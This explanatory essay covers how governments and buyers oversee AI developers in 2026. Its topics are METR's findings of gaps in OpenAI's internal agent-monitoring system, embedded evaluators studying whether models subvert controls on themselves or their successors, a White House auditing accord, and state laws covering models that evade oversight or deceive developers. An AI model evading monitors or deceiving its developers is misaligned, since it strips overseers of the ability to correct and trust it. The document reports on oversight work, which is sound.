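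By September 2026, the U.S. government may have been using Grok on its new AI website, America.gov. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) relies on a post that Musk shared, so the extent of Grok's role is uncertain. If the report is right, the government used Grok on a public website despite its past behaviour.

Agencies could argue that the offensive answers appeared on the social network X, where Grok may have had different instructions from the version they were buying. That is a fair reason to test the government version before rejecting it. But the Pentagon reacted far more strongly when Anthropic kept two limits on the use of Claude in 2026 than it had over Grok in 2025. Reducing harm to outsiders may therefore not be a high priority for a public buyer.

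### How did outsiders get to test OpenAI's internal systems?

AI developers use agents for their own work, and OpenAI monitors its agents with an automated system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested the system in 2026 and found gaps. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, though METR has not checked the fixes.

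METR described the test as a pilot for giving outside researchers deep access to a company's systems. Evaluators had long wanted such access, so the idea more likely came from them than from a customer. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), another evaluator explains why testing a finished model is not enough:

- A model may do harm inside the company long before its release.
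- The risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Customers cannot catch such incidents either, because they can only test the product they receive.

A wider programme followed, and customers don't seem to have prompted it either. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links the promise to the alarm over the Hugging Face attack and to a similar plan Anthropic had already announced. METR's findings describe OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July, so Altman's promise can't have prompted that earlier test.

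Ten days after the promise, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outsiders to test and the principles it wanted them to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for OpenAI to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is normal practice for security flaws, where early publication can help attackers, but it also means that OpenAI has influence over the rules for testing its own work.

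OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Buyers should value that right, because a report that finds no problems means little unless they know what the assessors could see.

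Critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even so, the assessors should learn things about OpenAI's internal agents that no customer could learn from a questionnaire.

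In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme partly because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". That may understate the pressure on the company. It had suffered a very public failure, and Anthropic, which had overtaken it in business customers, had made a similar pledge first. OpenAI may have worried that customers would trust Anthropic more. That would be indirect buyer pressure, like Microsoft's fear for .NET, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have given it as a reason.

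Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling an accord with the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it is voluntary.

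The companies accepted a set of deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have until the end of 2026 to hire an auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the commitment to hire one just by signing a contract.

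The government is a large customer of several of these companies, but it negotiated the accord as a government rather than as a buyer. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is now a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. He could presumably have proposed making AI contracts conditional on an audit. The government took a similar voluntary approach in June, when OpenAI agreed to let it review models before release under an executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

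### What do state laws require that buyers don't?

Three state laws deal with risks that most purchasing contracts leave out. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to large developers regardless of who their customers are.

| | What buyers obtain | What state laws require |
|---|---|---|
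| Main subject | Data and the product the buyer uses | Catastrophic risks |
| Safety plans | System cards, if the buyer requests them | Published safety frameworks |
| Reports of problems | GSA's clause: violations within 72 hours, to the contracting officer | New York: critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California: within 15 days |
| Outside checks | Auditors chosen by the vendor, and agencies' own tests | Illinois: annual independent audits from 2028 |
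| Penalty | Lost business, termination or a False Claims Act case | New York: up to $1 million for a first violation |

A developer's framework describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California requires the framework to cover risks from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. No common purchasing contract covers these risks. California also protects employees who report certain dangers, whereas the False Claims Act helps an insider only if the company has cheated the government out of money.

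Public reports and frameworks also help buyers. A hospital can read a developer's framework without negotiating for it, and can compare it with a competitor's. But the developer writes its own framework, so the hospital may still find it hard to judge whether the plan is any good. The hospital should at least learn more from Illinois's audits about whether the developer keeps its promises.

The laws might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, an attack that worried much of the industry. California treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

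The fines are also small for companies of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. Losing one average large customer, at $2.2 million a year, could cost it more than New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Such a customer could put more financial pressure on Anthropic than the state can, if it had a reason to.

Ordinary misuse mostly falls outside both kinds of pressure. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a fraudster uses a model to write to another bank's customers, the harm will normally be far below those thresholds. The other bank has good reason to complain, but it may not be the developer's customer, and it probably doesn't know which developer to call.
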